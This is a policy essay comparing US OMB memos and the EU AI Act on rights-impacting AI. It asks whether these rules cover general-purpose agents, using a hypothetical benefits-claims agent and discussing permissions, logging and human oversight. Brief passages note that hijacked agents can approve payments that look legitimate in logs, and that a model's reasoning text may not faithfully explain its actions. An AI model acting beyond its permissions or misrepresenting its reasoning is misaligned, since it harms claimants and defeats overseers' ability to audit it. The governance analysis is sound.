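# Whether government rules for rights-impacting AI carry over to general-purpose agents

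## The rules for rights-impacting AI and what a general-purpose agent is

Governments use artificial intelligence to match faces, flag suspicious benefit claims, screen job applicants and estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. Mistakes can deprive people of money, jobs or liberty, so some governments require officials to apply safeguards before relying on AI for these tasks. In the United States, the safeguards for federal bodies come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues management instructions to the executive branch. The European Union's safeguards are in a statute, the AI Act.

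Most of the systems that the American rules name do one job, such as reading licence plates, detecting gunshots or scoring credit. Developers have since built agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions with tools. A general-purpose agent is one that its users can set to many kinds of task. People disagree about whether assessments, tests, human override and appeals designed for systems like fraud scores still protect people when the system picks its own steps. Some think the existing rules already cover agents. Others would keep the rules and add controls made for agents, or would move much of the duty onto AI developers and supervise the systems continuously.

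### The 2024 memo

The American safeguards begin with OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memo known as M-24-10 that created a category called rights-impacting AI. A system belongs in this category when its output serves as "a principal basis for a decision or action" about a specific person or organisation, and that decision has a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, civil liberties or privacy; their equal opportunities, for instance in education, housing, credit and employment; or their access to critical government services such as healthcare or social services. A system therefore falls outside the category if nobody relies on its output or if the decision is trivial.

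OMB listed fourteen purposes that it presumed to be rights-impacting, so government agencies did not have to rely on the definition alone. These included decisions on eligibility for government benefits and the detection of benefit fraud. An agency could rebut the presumption only through its Chief AI Officer, a senior official every agency had to appoint, and only with a documented risk assessment of the particular system. A related category, safety-impacting AI, covered things like dams, vehicles and medical devices.

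Agencies had to follow nine minimum practices for AI in either category, including three before using it. First, the agency had to write an impact assessment covering the AI's intended purpose and expected benefit, how it might fail, whom the failures would affect, and the quality of the data behind it. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not supposed to use the AI. Second, the agency had to test the AI in conditions as close as possible to actual use. Third, an office not directly involved in building the system, such as an AI oversight board, had to review the assessment and the test results.

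The other six practices ran for as long as the AI did:

- Agencies had to monitor the system for degraded performance and for changes in its effect on rights and safety.
- At least once a year, and after any significant modification, people had to review the risks again and repeat the real-world testing.
- When new risks turned up, the agency had to reduce them, or stop using the AI if it couldn't bring them down to an acceptable level.
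- Operators needed training, partly to counter automation bias, the human tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it.
- Agencies had to identify the decisions or actions that the AI was not allowed to take without additional human oversight, and to build in a fail-safe where a person could not step in at once.
- The public had to get notice, through a plain-language entry in the agency's published inventory of AI uses and a timely notice to people dealing with a service that relied on AI.

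OMB added six more requirements for rights-impacting AI. Before using the AI, an agency had to consult affected communities, test whether the AI performed significantly worse for some demographic groups, and mitigate disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. During use, it had to monitor for discrimination and notify people when the AI's use led to a decision against them, such as a denied benefit. It also had to offer timely human consideration to anyone who contested the result, and let people opt out in favour of a human alternative. The last two requirements applied only "where practicable".

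An agency that could not do all this by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the AI until it could. This applied to systems already in use, though OMB could grant one extension of up to a year for a particular use. Only OMB enforces the duty. According to a footnote, the memo governs agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights for the public, so a claimant who never received a notice could not sue on the basis of the memo alone. The memo that replaced it contains the same footnote.

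### The replacement of April 2025

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, rescinded and replaced the 2024 memo ten weeks after President Trump signed an executive order on removing barriers to American AI. The White House (2025) presented the change as deregulation. Lynne Parker, of its science and technology office, said the new guidance would "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions".

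OMB merged the two categories into one, high-impact AI, but kept the core of the test. An output must still serve as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. That effect can now be on any of six things, including civil rights, access to government services, critical infrastructure and strategic assets. OMB also stated that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision.

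The two lists of fourteen presumed purposes became a single list of fifteen. Detecting emotions, catching students who cheat, advising on child custody and protecting the integrity of elections are no longer listed, although any of these could still meet the definition. Removing a listed use from the category also became easier, because an "appropriate agency official" can now decide that it is not high-impact and notify the Chief AI Officer in writing. In 2024, the Chief AI Officer had to make that decision personally.

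OMB reduced the practices from fifteen to seven: pre-deployment testing, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, operator training, human oversight, remedies or appeals, and a channel for feedback. It merged several of the old duties into others, so the requirements shrank less than the count did. The table follows the original fifteen.

| Safeguard in 2024 | What agencies had to do under M-24-10 | What they must do under M-25-21 | Result |
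|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Set out purpose, risks and data; not use the AI unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | Set out purpose, data, model capability, effects on rights, and costs; an official signs to accept the risk | Kept, with a looser test |
| Real-world testing | Test in conditions close to actual use and show that the benefits will follow | Test before deployment, with plans that reflect expected real-world outcomes | Weakened |
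| Independent evaluation | Have an uninvolved office check that the AI works and is worth its risks | Have an uninvolved reviewer identify concerns for the impact assessment | Weakened |
| Ongoing monitoring | Monitor performance and effects on rights and safety | Monitor performance, security and adverse impacts, "where feasible" | Kept, with a qualifier |
| Regular risk review | Review and retest at least yearly | Reassess on a schedule that the agency sets | Weakened |
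| Mitigation of new risks | Reduce them or stop | Reduce them or stop | Kept |
| Operator training | Train staff, including against automation bias | Train staff | Kept |
| Human oversight | Identify what the AI may not do without a person; provide a fail-safe | Provide "suitable" oversight, and a fail-safe when practicable | Weakened |
| Public notice | Describe the AI in the inventory and notify people who deal with it | Describe the AI in the inventory | Dropped as a separate duty |
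| Testing for disparities between groups | Test, then mitigate | Describe data on protected classes and plans to mitigate unlawful discrimination | Dropped as a separate duty |
| Monitoring for discrimination | Monitor for it specifically | Look for civil rights violations within general monitoring | Weakened |
| Consultation | Consult affected communities | Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate | Weakened |
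| Notice of an adverse decision | Notify the person | No duty | Dropped |
| Human consideration and remedy | Provide both, where practicable | Provide human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | Kept |
| Opt-out | Offer a human alternative, where practicable | Offer a choice in pilots only, when possible | Dropped outside pilots |

The cuts fall mostly on duties owed to the person affected by the decision. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), a comparison of the two memos for the Federation of American Scientists, describes a move "from proactive discrimination mitigation and opt-outs to post-hoc remedies and appeals", and the memos support that description on this point. An appeal is most useful to someone who knows that AI was involved in the decision, but the duty to tell them was among those cut.

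A less obvious change to human oversight is that agencies no longer have an explicit duty to write down which decisions an AI may not make alone. This hardly matters for a system that produces a score, since a score has no effect until somebody acts on it. But an agent acts itself, and its operators would need roughly that list to set its permissions.

One provision on testing, relevant to any AI an agency buys, survived almost word for word. An agency without access to the source code, the model or the data must find another way to test. It can query the service and observe the outputs, or give the vendor evaluation data and get the results back. The strongest commercial models usually reach agencies as a service, so most agencies would test an agent this way.

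### Waivers, pilots and exclusions

An agency has several ways around the minimum practices, and they differ a good deal in how much paperwork they leave behind.

The Chief AI Officer can waive one or more practices for a specific application after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer may not delegate this decision. The agency reports the waiver to OMB within 30 days, renews its certification every year and publishes a summary with the reasons. The 2025 memo uses the same waiver test as the old one, word for word. Langevin reads the 2025 standard as broader and more permissive, which may be true of the surrounding memo's tone.

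Pilots are the real novelty. In 2024 OMB encouraged agencies to use pilots as the last stage of testing, with strong monitoring and safeguards in place. Since April 2025 a pilot has been exempt from the minimum practices altogether if it meets four conditions:

- it is of limited scale and duration;
- the Chief AI Officer has certified it, and the agency tracks the certification centrally;
- people who may interact with the AI can opt in and out, when possible, with enough notice to make an informed choice;
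- the agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

OMB did not define "limited" in numbers. The gap could be large, because FedScoop, a federal technology trade publication, found that most of the AI uses in the government's 2025 inventory were still in pre-deployment or pilot phases.

Some uses are exempt from the minimum practices. Neither memo covers AI used as a component of a national security system, for which OMB points to separate policies. The intelligence agencies don't have to follow the practices, though OMB encourages them to. The Defense Department must follow them for systems that aren't national security systems, but it doesn't have to list its individual uses. OMB also excludes basic and applied research, unless the aim is to develop an AI application for an agency.

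### What has happened since

M-25-21 gave agencies a year, until 3 April 2026, to document the seven practices for every high-impact use or safely discontinue it. They do this one use case at a time. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as the specific scenario in which an agency uses AI to advance its mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public. Agencies have to answer the inventory's questions about testing, monitoring, fail-safes and appeals only for fully deployed high-impact cases. According to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), 56 agencies reported 3,611 individual use cases, up from 1,757 the year before.

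Compliance was patchy. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had met the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses. It had moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them, so the requirement no longer applied to them. The Department of Energy relabeled two Microsoft products, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, from high-impact to not high-impact. Homeland Security, Justice and Health and Human Services were among the departments that had posted no update. Hardly any agencies had used a waiver. Energy had one for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it didn't class the tool as high-impact.

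So reclassification mattered more than waivers, at least in that first round. Some of it may have been correct, since an office assistant that drafts emails is not a principal basis for any important decision or action. But Copilot is also the most general-purpose kind of software discussed here, and it is hard to say in the abstract what the principal effect of such a tool will be.

OMB does not seem to have changed the memo. OMB's own list of memoranda, as it stood on 9 July 2026, runs up to one of 24 June and contains nothing that replaces M-25-21. The closest thing to an amendment is OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which concerns the terms on which agencies buy large language models, the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots and agents. The high-impact category was apparently still in use in late August 2026.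 FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reported that the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources office, thought AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants would probably not fall into the category that calls for extra risk management. (Hiring and pre-employment screening are on OMB's list of presumed high-impact purposes, so the office was presumably relying on the principal-basis test.)

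None of the minimum practices in the two memos were written specifically for agents. Federal advice on agents has focused on cybersecurity. In May 2026, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and foreign partners released a guide to adopting agents carefully. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Weekly Roundup* (2026) described it as the first dedicated federal guidance on the cybersecurity risks of autonomous agents. Such a guide can help keep attackers out of a benefits system, but that doesn't ensure that claimants get fair decisions from it.

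### From classifiers to general-purpose agents

A single-purpose classifier takes one kind of input and returns one kind of output. A fraud classifier, for example, takes the fields of a benefit claim and returns a score. A tester can run it on ten thousand old claims whose outcomes are known and count the errors. The score has no effect until an official reads it and acts on it.

An agent works in a loop. Its operators give a language model a goal in ordinary words and descriptions of the tools it may call, such as a database query, an email account or a payment system. The model generates a call to one of the tools, other software carries out the call, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next step. The loop continues until the model's output indicates that the task is finished, or until someone or something stops it.

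Anyone assessing such a system has to consider that its steps aren't fixed in advance, so it may handle two similar claims differently. If it misreads a letter at step 3, the error can affect every later step, up to step 40. Its steps also change things in the world as they happen, and some changes, such as a sent email, can't be undone. And staff can give the same agent a new kind of work by typing a new instruction, without buying, building or retraining anything.

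The memos still cover agents. Both use the definition of AI that Congress wrote into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. That definition already includes "an intelligent software agent" that achieves goals by planning, deciding and acting. OMB added that it covers fully autonomous systems, with or without human oversight. The definition excludes automation that only follows rules people wrote.

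The companies that build the models behind agents also test those models. In a frontier model evaluation, the developer or an outside body tests a leading AI model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. Developers usually publish the results alongside the model in a report called a system card. In 2024 OMB recommended that agencies obtain documents of this kind when they buy AI, and encouraged them to ask vendors of generative AI for the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), but it made neither a minimum practice.

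Some federal officials would like agents to work with little supervision. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said in October 2026 that the government no longer had the resources to keep a person in the loop. Rojas wanted the tools to "do the work, and then report back to us", with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring of the networks they run on. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, argued for keeping humans in the loop. Rojas works in technology rather than on benefit claims, but the shortage of resources Rojas described is not limited to IT.

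Suppose a federal benefits agency hands its claims, 1,000 a day, to a general-purpose agent. The agent takes about 40 actions on each claim, or about 40,000 a day. It reads letters, queries databases, writes to claimants and drafts decisions, and it can suspend a payment.

Suppose a claimant writes to say that she has changed jobs. The agent reads the letter, pulls up her file, queries a wage database and finds two employers in the same month. That could be fraud, an ordinary overlap between an old job and a new one, or a clerical error. The agent writes to her asking for pay slips. If she hasn't replied by the time it next checks the file, it may suspend her payment and draft a decision that she is no longer eligible. A fraud classifier would have produced one number for her claim, and a caseworker would have done everything else.

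OMB's 2025 list of presumed high-impact purposes includes ruling on requests for benefits, determining continued eligibility and detecting fraud, and this agent does all three. Its 40 actions are harder to classify individually. The drafted decision may go to an official for signature, while the suspension may take effect without review. The letter asking for pay slips doesn't decide the claim, but the claimant may lose her benefits because it is confusing or goes to an old address. The agency could also call the first six months a pilot and postpone most of these questions, though the memo doesn't settle whether 1,000 claims a day counts as limited in scale.

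## The case that the existing rules already cover agents

Someone who thinks the existing rules are enough would start with a claimant who can't pay her rent because her benefits were wrongly stopped. She is in the same position whether a caseworker or an agent misread her letter. If the safeguards are meant to prevent wrongly stopped benefits, a government should apply them whenever benefits are stopped, and it needn't care much how the software works.

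Another argument is practical, that rules naming a technology go out of date. A law on "AI agents" would need to define an agent, and any definition gives vendors a reason to build products that sit just outside it, for instance by having a person click "continue" every 40 steps. The history of the AI Act gives this some support. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, Parliament and the Council made changes that included a whole chapter on general-purpose models. The list of high-risk uses was easier to apply to new technology. The Commission brought agents under it with only a few sentences in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), without changing the statute.

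The argument that existing AI rules cover agents is narrower than the claim that ordinary law is enough and governments never needed AI rules. The European Commission rejects the broader claim on its introductory *AI Act* page, concluding that existing legislation gives some protection but not enough. Its reason is that people often can't find out why an AI system reached a decision, so someone turned down for a job or a public benefit may struggle to show that the treatment was unfair. That reasoning applies to agents at least as well as to systems that score people. It supports having rules for AI, but it doesn't show that agents need a separate set.

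Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for looking at uses. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), they argued that nobody can judge whether a model is safe without specifying the context in which people will use it. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from phishing, so the defences against phishing have to be outside the model. This is a reason to put duties on whoever deploys a system, since the deployer knows the context. But they don't claim that today's rules suffice for agents, and their essay is mostly about misuse, not government decisions.

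### What the American memo covers

In the United States, the argument can rest on the wording of OMB's memo, which covers fully autonomous systems and applies to actions as well as decisions. The test is whether the AI's output was a principal basis for what happened, and an agent that acts alone meets it more plainly than a tool that advises. An official who stops a payment after seeing a fraud score can say the score was only one of several things they considered, and that may be hard to disprove. No one can say this about a suspension that an agent carries out alone, because no official considered anything. An agency might have an official approve suspensions in batches of 200 and call that official the decision-maker, but the approval alone wouldn't change the classification, because OMB has said that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

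OMB regulates use cases, so the agency doesn't have to classify each of the agent's 40 actions, including small steps such as the letter asking for pay slips. It lists and assesses "determining continued eligibility", which covers everything the agent does on the claim. This seems right for an agent with one assignment. The approach is harder to apply if staff keep giving the agent new assignments, because somebody has to notice that a new use case has begun.

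The Office of Personnel Management read the category more narrowly when it considered hiring tools. But its view concerned AI that supports a human evaluator, so an agency whose agent rejected applicants by itself could rely on it much less.

If only the harm matters, as the appeal to technology neutrality implies, the rules should cover simple programs too. Suppose an agency replaced the agent with an ordinary program that suspends every claimant who has two employers in the same month. The claimant would still lose her payment, but the minimum practices wouldn't apply, because OMB's definition excludes automation that only follows rules people wrote. The EU draws a similar line. In the general part of its draft, the European Commission notes that not every automated decision-making system falls within the AI Act. This doesn't count against covering agents, which are on the regulated side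 of both lines.

### How the EU would classify the claims agent

The AI Act reaches a similar result in a different way. An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a car or a toy, or because its purpose is among the uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, from biometrics to the courts. One entry is for systems that public authorities, or contractors acting on their behalf, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits.

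The classification depends on the system's intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use intended by the provider (the organisation that supplies the system), as specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider must make the assessment before the system goes on the market.

The European Commission would not let a provider keep a general-purpose agent out of the high-risk category simply by never mentioning benefits. If the provider's materials present the system as broadly applicable and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, then its intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk, particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. This is a demanding default for general-purpose agents, because their main selling point is that they can do almost anything. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is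 not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote them.

A provider could also split the agent into parts and argue that each part does something harmless. The provider could then try to use an exemption in the Act, which the Commission calls the filter. A provider can take a system out of the high-risk category if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves something a person has already finished, detects patterns in past human decisions, or prepares for a later assessment. The table applies the Commission's examples to some tasks a claims agent might do, as if each belonged to a separate product.

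| Task | Classification of a system that did only this | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Translating an application | Exempt | A necessary step, but not decisive for eligibility |
| Spotting an incomplete form so that it goes back to the applicant | Could be exempt | A narrow procedural task |
| Telling a caseworker the claimant's age | Exempt | The system gives existing facts, which the caseworker must review |
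| Answering a caseworker's legal question about a particular claim | High-risk | The answer materially influences the decision |
| Flagging a claim for a human fraud check | High-risk | The flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal |
| Recommending whether to pay unemployment benefit | High-risk | The system evaluates eligibility |

If one agent does all of these things, the exemptions go. Where several systems jointly influence an individual decision, the European Commission would treat the whole configuration as a single system. It applies this expressly to "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions" when the actions together serve a high-risk purpose. So even the translation would be part of a high-risk system. In another passage, the Commission seems to go further and close the filter to any part of an agentic system, although it keeps the exemption elsewhere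 for functions that are genuinely separable. (The passage also refers readers to a paragraph on an unrelated subject, so the drafting presumably needs another round.)

In the Commission's view, adding a person doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk either, because human involvement can't change what the system is for. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from a high-risk classification. A provider may cite the person's role only as evidence that the system's task is procedural or preparatory.

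A system that profiles people can never use the exemption, so the claims agent would probably lose it on this ground too. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the EU's 2016 data protection law, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. An agent working out whether a woman with two employers has committed fraud is very likely doing this. The definition doesn't name a technology, and it has lasted. The Commission interprets it using guidelines that European data protection authorities issued in February 2018, when no vendor was selling language-model agents to benefits offices.

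Lawyers who advise providers have read the draft similarly. The law firm Wilson Sonsini wrote in its WSGR Data Advisor that the draft's examples suggest the Commission means to apply the high-risk rules broadly. To illustrate how the Commission would combine systems, the firm used AI agents that feed data to a decision-making system. Pinsent Masons quoted a lawyer named Horion, who called the Commission's treatment of joined-up components "a particularly helpful signal" given how common agentic systems are becoming.

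Unlike the list in the American memo, the European list in Annex III is exhaustive, so a harmful use missing from it is not high-risk, however closely it resembles a listed one. The Commission gives the example of tax remission, which doesn't count as a public benefit even when people depend on the money. An agent that wrongly refused poor families tax relief would fall outside the benefits entry, even though one that wrongly refused them housing benefit would be covered. OMB's list only adds presumptions to a general test, so an unlisted use can still qualify. The Commission has to review Annex III every year and can add uses without a new statute, subject to conditions in the Act. A list of uses can go out of date, as a definition of a technology can, but the list is easier to update.

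### When the provider excludes the use on paper

The European classification depends heavily on what the provider writes, which is the weakest point in the argument. Two companies could sell nearly identical office agents. One advertises its agent for "any task" but forbids benefits decisions in the terms of service. The other excludes benefits decisions in its contracts, manuals and advertising, and never gives an example that hints at them. Under the draft, only the first company's agent is high-risk. But a city's benefits office could still buy the second agent, and its caseworkers could start pasting claims into it.

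The office does exactly what the first company's customers do, but the provider didn't intend this use, so it falls outside the intended purpose. The European Commission says explicitly that misuse of a system is by definition outside its intended purpose, even when the misuse is reasonably foreseeable. The same customer behaviour therefore counts as intended use if the provider was careless but as misuse if the provider was careful, in which case the provider has no high-risk duties.

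The Commission's answer relies on Article 25 of the Act. A deployer, meaning the organisation that puts a system to use, may take on the provider's obligations if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. This rule explicitly covers general-purpose systems. The provider's duties can therefore pass to the benefits office when it ignores the manual. This seems a sound incentive, since an office that knows about Article 25 will hesitate before doing so.

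It does less for the claimant. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a provider of a high-risk system has to run risk and quality management systems, govern the training data, monitor the system after sale, register it in a public database and maintain detailed technical documentation. A city office that rents an agent as a service has never seen the training data and can't document how somebody else's model works. It could test the agent on old claims and keep good records. To meet much of the rest, it would realistically need help from the company that provides the agent, or it would have to stop using the agent. That company has already said in writing that it doesn't want to be involved in benefits decisions.

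It is also unclear what counts as modifying the intended purpose. Retraining a model for benefits work surely counts. A caseworker typing a new instruction is a harder case, and that is how general-purpose agents are usually put to new uses. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle this.

The draft doesn't directly address a provider whose own usage records show that customers are ignoring the exclusion. The Commission lists evidence of intended purpose such as contracts, usage policies, sales materials and technical documentation, nearly all of which the provider writes. A company with consistent paperwork could argue that its agent is still outside the category, even with a hundred benefits offices among its customers. A regulator might plausibly reply that selling to benefits offices is itself a kind of product positioning, but the Commission hasn't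 made that argument.

Regulators may also have trouble finding out. A provider that uses the filter has to document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. National market surveillance authorities can check the classification, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. But a provider that has excluded all high-risk uses doesn't need the filter, because its agent was never in the high-risk category, so it doesn't have to register anything. Some countries may not have an authority to do the checking. Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, noted that the Commission's list of national contacts, last updated on 7 September, still showed no designated authority for several member states.

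This gap hardly exists in the United States. OMB's requirements apply to the agency that uses the AI, so a federal benefits office couldn't escape them by pointing to a vendor's terms of service. But agencies classify their own uses, which creates a similar gap. The Department of Energy, for example, moved two Copilot products out of the high-impact category. In both places, whoever would have to meet the requirements makes the first decision about whether they apply. This is a problem for fraud scores too, but it is worse for agents because they are much easier to present as office assistants.

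### Rules that have not started to apply

The argument that the European rules cover agents rests so far on the wording of the rules, because the high-risk duties haven't started. EU legislators postponed the duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. They did this through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June 2026, though the European Parliament's research note dates the adoption to 29 May.

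Part of the reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows the EU's harmonised standards can presume that it complies with the corresponding requirements, so it does not have to work out what the Act's general wording demands. The Commission requested these standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others. The Act may therefore have needed no amendment to cover agents, but most of the detailed instructions for complying with it are missing, both for agents and for other AI systems.

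The classification guidelines are late as well. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the Commission was expected to publish them by 2 February 2026 but didn't publish a draft until 19 May. It took comments until 23 June and had no formal timetable for adopting a final version. No final version seems to have appeared by late November. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But they still carry some weight because, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard pointed out, national authorities are expected to follow them.

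Other parts are just as unfinished. Certain deployers will have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it, which is the nearest European equivalent to OMB's impact assessment. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that this duty also begins on 2 December 2027 and that the Commission was taking comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027. At a meeting on 16 November, members of the Act's Advisory Forum discussed whether to make AI agents a subject of their future advice, which suggests they did not think the Commission's few sentences had settled the matter.

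Public bodies may have even longer. The European Commission explains in the draft that the Act covers systems already on the market before a cut-off date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. It gives that date as 2 August 2026. If such systems are intended for public authorities, their providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply, even if the design hasn't changed. A fraud-scoring system can run unchanged for years, so the 2030 deadline might apply to it. But providers of agents tend to replace the underlying model every few months. If a new model counts as a significant design change, an agent would come under the rules years before the fraud-scoring system.

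## The case for keeping the rules and adding controls made for agents

Two benefits offices can use agents for the same purpose but face very different risks. Suppose one office's agent can read files and draft decisions, while the other's can also suspend payments. Both agents determine continued eligibility, so under OMB's memo both are high-impact and both offices must follow the same seven minimum practices. People who want controls made for agents accept this and think the rules' aims are sound. But they also think an agent's risk depends partly on its permissions, which a list of purposes doesn't capture.

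Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives the fullest official version of this view in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA says that older principles such as transparency, accountability and fairness still apply, but that organisations have to translate them for agents. It distinguishes an agent's action-space (the actions its tools and permissions allow) from its autonomy (how far it sets its own steps). It wants organisations to weigh both, along with what the agent is used for, how sensitive the data is and whether the agent's actions can be undone.

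Some research on public administration also suggests that purpose is too coarse a guide. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) sort government systems into five types: hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic. They think a technical distinction is worth making if it changes what a system means for a public value, such as accountability or non-discrimination. They think risk tiers based on use fail this test because they can group a predictive policing model with a hospital triage assistant, although bias arises differently in the two. Their advice is mainly for researchers, and they don't argue for a separate law on agents, but their reasoning counts against the view that an official only needs to know what a system is for.

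The timing of oversight is also a problem. Oversight in public bodies tends to consist of occasional approvals by separate compliance units, according to work by Schmitz and colleagues (2025) cited in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026). An agent works continuously and across departments. If the benefits agency reassesses its agent once a year, the agent will handle about 365,000 claims between reviews, and the wage database it queries may belong to another department with its own privacy office. Safin and Balta report that the earlier work recommends building governance into the agent's daily operation instead of adding it afterwards. The controls below are attempts to do this.

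### How the controls would work

**Identity.** A database or payment system carries out a request only with a valid credential, such as a password or a digital token. The quickest way to get an agent running is to lend it a caseworker's credential. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as a common practice that leaves gaps in accountability. If the agent suspends a payment under a caseworker's login, the file will show that the caseworker did it.

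NIST would give each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system operating it. It also favours credentials that expire quickly, because people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, and anyone who finds a permanent key can keep using it. IMDA would add a central register of agents and a record of the capacity in which each one acted. An agency that discovered a faulty agent could then cancel its credentials and list every claim it had handled.

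Under **least privilege**, an agent has only the tools and data it needs for its task. The claims agent can open the file of the claimant it is working on but no others, and it can read the wage database but not edit it. IMDA recommends enforcing such limits in software outside the model where possible. The model may not follow a prompt that tells it not to open other files, but an access control blocks the request whatever the model generates. IMDA also advises that nobody should be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves, so a trainee couldn't use the claims agent to see files that are closed to trainees.

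Controls made for agents can limit spending and irreversible acts. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. As IMDA describes the system, the human resources director issues a digital credential before each run that specifies which employee records the agent may use and caps expense claims and the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. Salaries and account numbers stay inside that hardware, so the agent can't leak them.

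A benefits agency could copy the spending ceiling, but it would protect the treasury more than the claimants, because wrongly suspending someone's benefits doesn't spend any money. The agency would also need a limit on suspensions, say 20 a day, after which the agent would have to stop until someone found out why there were so many.

To address irreversible acts, Safin and Balta of fortiss, a Bavarian software research institute, offer a five-level scale of what a system can see and change. The table applies the scale to the claims agent.

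| Level | What the system can do | Example from the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work on text that a person supplies | Summarise a letter that a caseworker pastes in |
| 2 | Use safe local tools, with no access to outside systems | Check a form for missing fields and conflicting dates |
| 3 | Read outside sources without changing them | Look up a claimant's wages |
| 4 | Make changes that are cheap to undo | Leave a draft suspension in the file |
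| 5 | Make changes that are costly to undo | Suspend the payment |

The agency could allow an agent to act at levels 1 to 4 but withhold the permission needed to put a suspension into effect. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the act, so a suspension stays at level 5 even if an official signs it.

The levels are harder to apply than they look. IMDA counts sending a message as irreversible, which would put the letter asking for pay slips at level 5. An official might need only a minute to reverse a suspension in the database, but by then the claimant may have missed her rent. An agency that asked only its IT department what can be undone would misjudge the suspension.

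Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose a more exotic limit, which is to ration the computing power an agent runs on. People with a stake in the agent contribute a special currency for or against it. A formula adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total:

$$S = \left(\sum_j \sqrt{c_j}\right)^2$$

Five supporters who give 4 each score 100, and one opponent who gives 36 scores 36, so the supporters win even though they gave less in total. If their lead is large enough, the agent gets a licence for a metered amount of computing power, up to a safety ceiling that no vote can raise. This is a clever way to stop a rich participant from buying the result, but it would suit a benefits office badly. If 990 claimants got their money on time, 10 wrongly lost it and everyone gave 1, the agent's supporters would win by 980,100 to 100. Limiting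 computing power would do little to prevent more wrongful suspensions, because each one uses hardly any. Chandra and colleagues restrict the idea to agents whose effects are reversible and grow with the computing power they use, and so far it is only a theoretical model.

**Action logs.** A log can record each tool call the agent makes, with its inputs and result. IMDA recommends that records of failures be impossible to delete, and that organisations set alerts for events such as an attempt to open a forbidden file. Staff in the benefits office won't read 40,000 entries a day, so the office would depend heavily on those alerts. IMDA acknowledges that organisations struggle to get useful information from logs this large, particularly in real time.

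Logs are also better evidence of what an agent did than of why it did it. Many models produce text that looks like an account of their reasoning, but IMDA warns that this text may not faithfully explain the agent's actions. An attacker who takes over an agent with too many permissions can also approve payments that look legitimate in the log, according to Enterprise Security Tech, a trade publication.

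Safin and Balta also use a five-level scale of autonomy, adapted from earlier work and based on the person's role. At level 1 the person commands each subtask. At level 2 the person and the agent work on the case together, and at level 3 the agent leads the planning but checks its direction with the person. At level 4 the agent does the work but waits for approval before consequential actions, and at level 5 the person only monitors it. Safin and Balta argue that the less chance a person has to correct an agent's mistakes, the less the agent should be able to change. A claims agent that suspends payments without review is at level 5 for both autonomy and reach. They consider this combination the hardest to deploy, partly because models still make things up and partly because of legal requirements.

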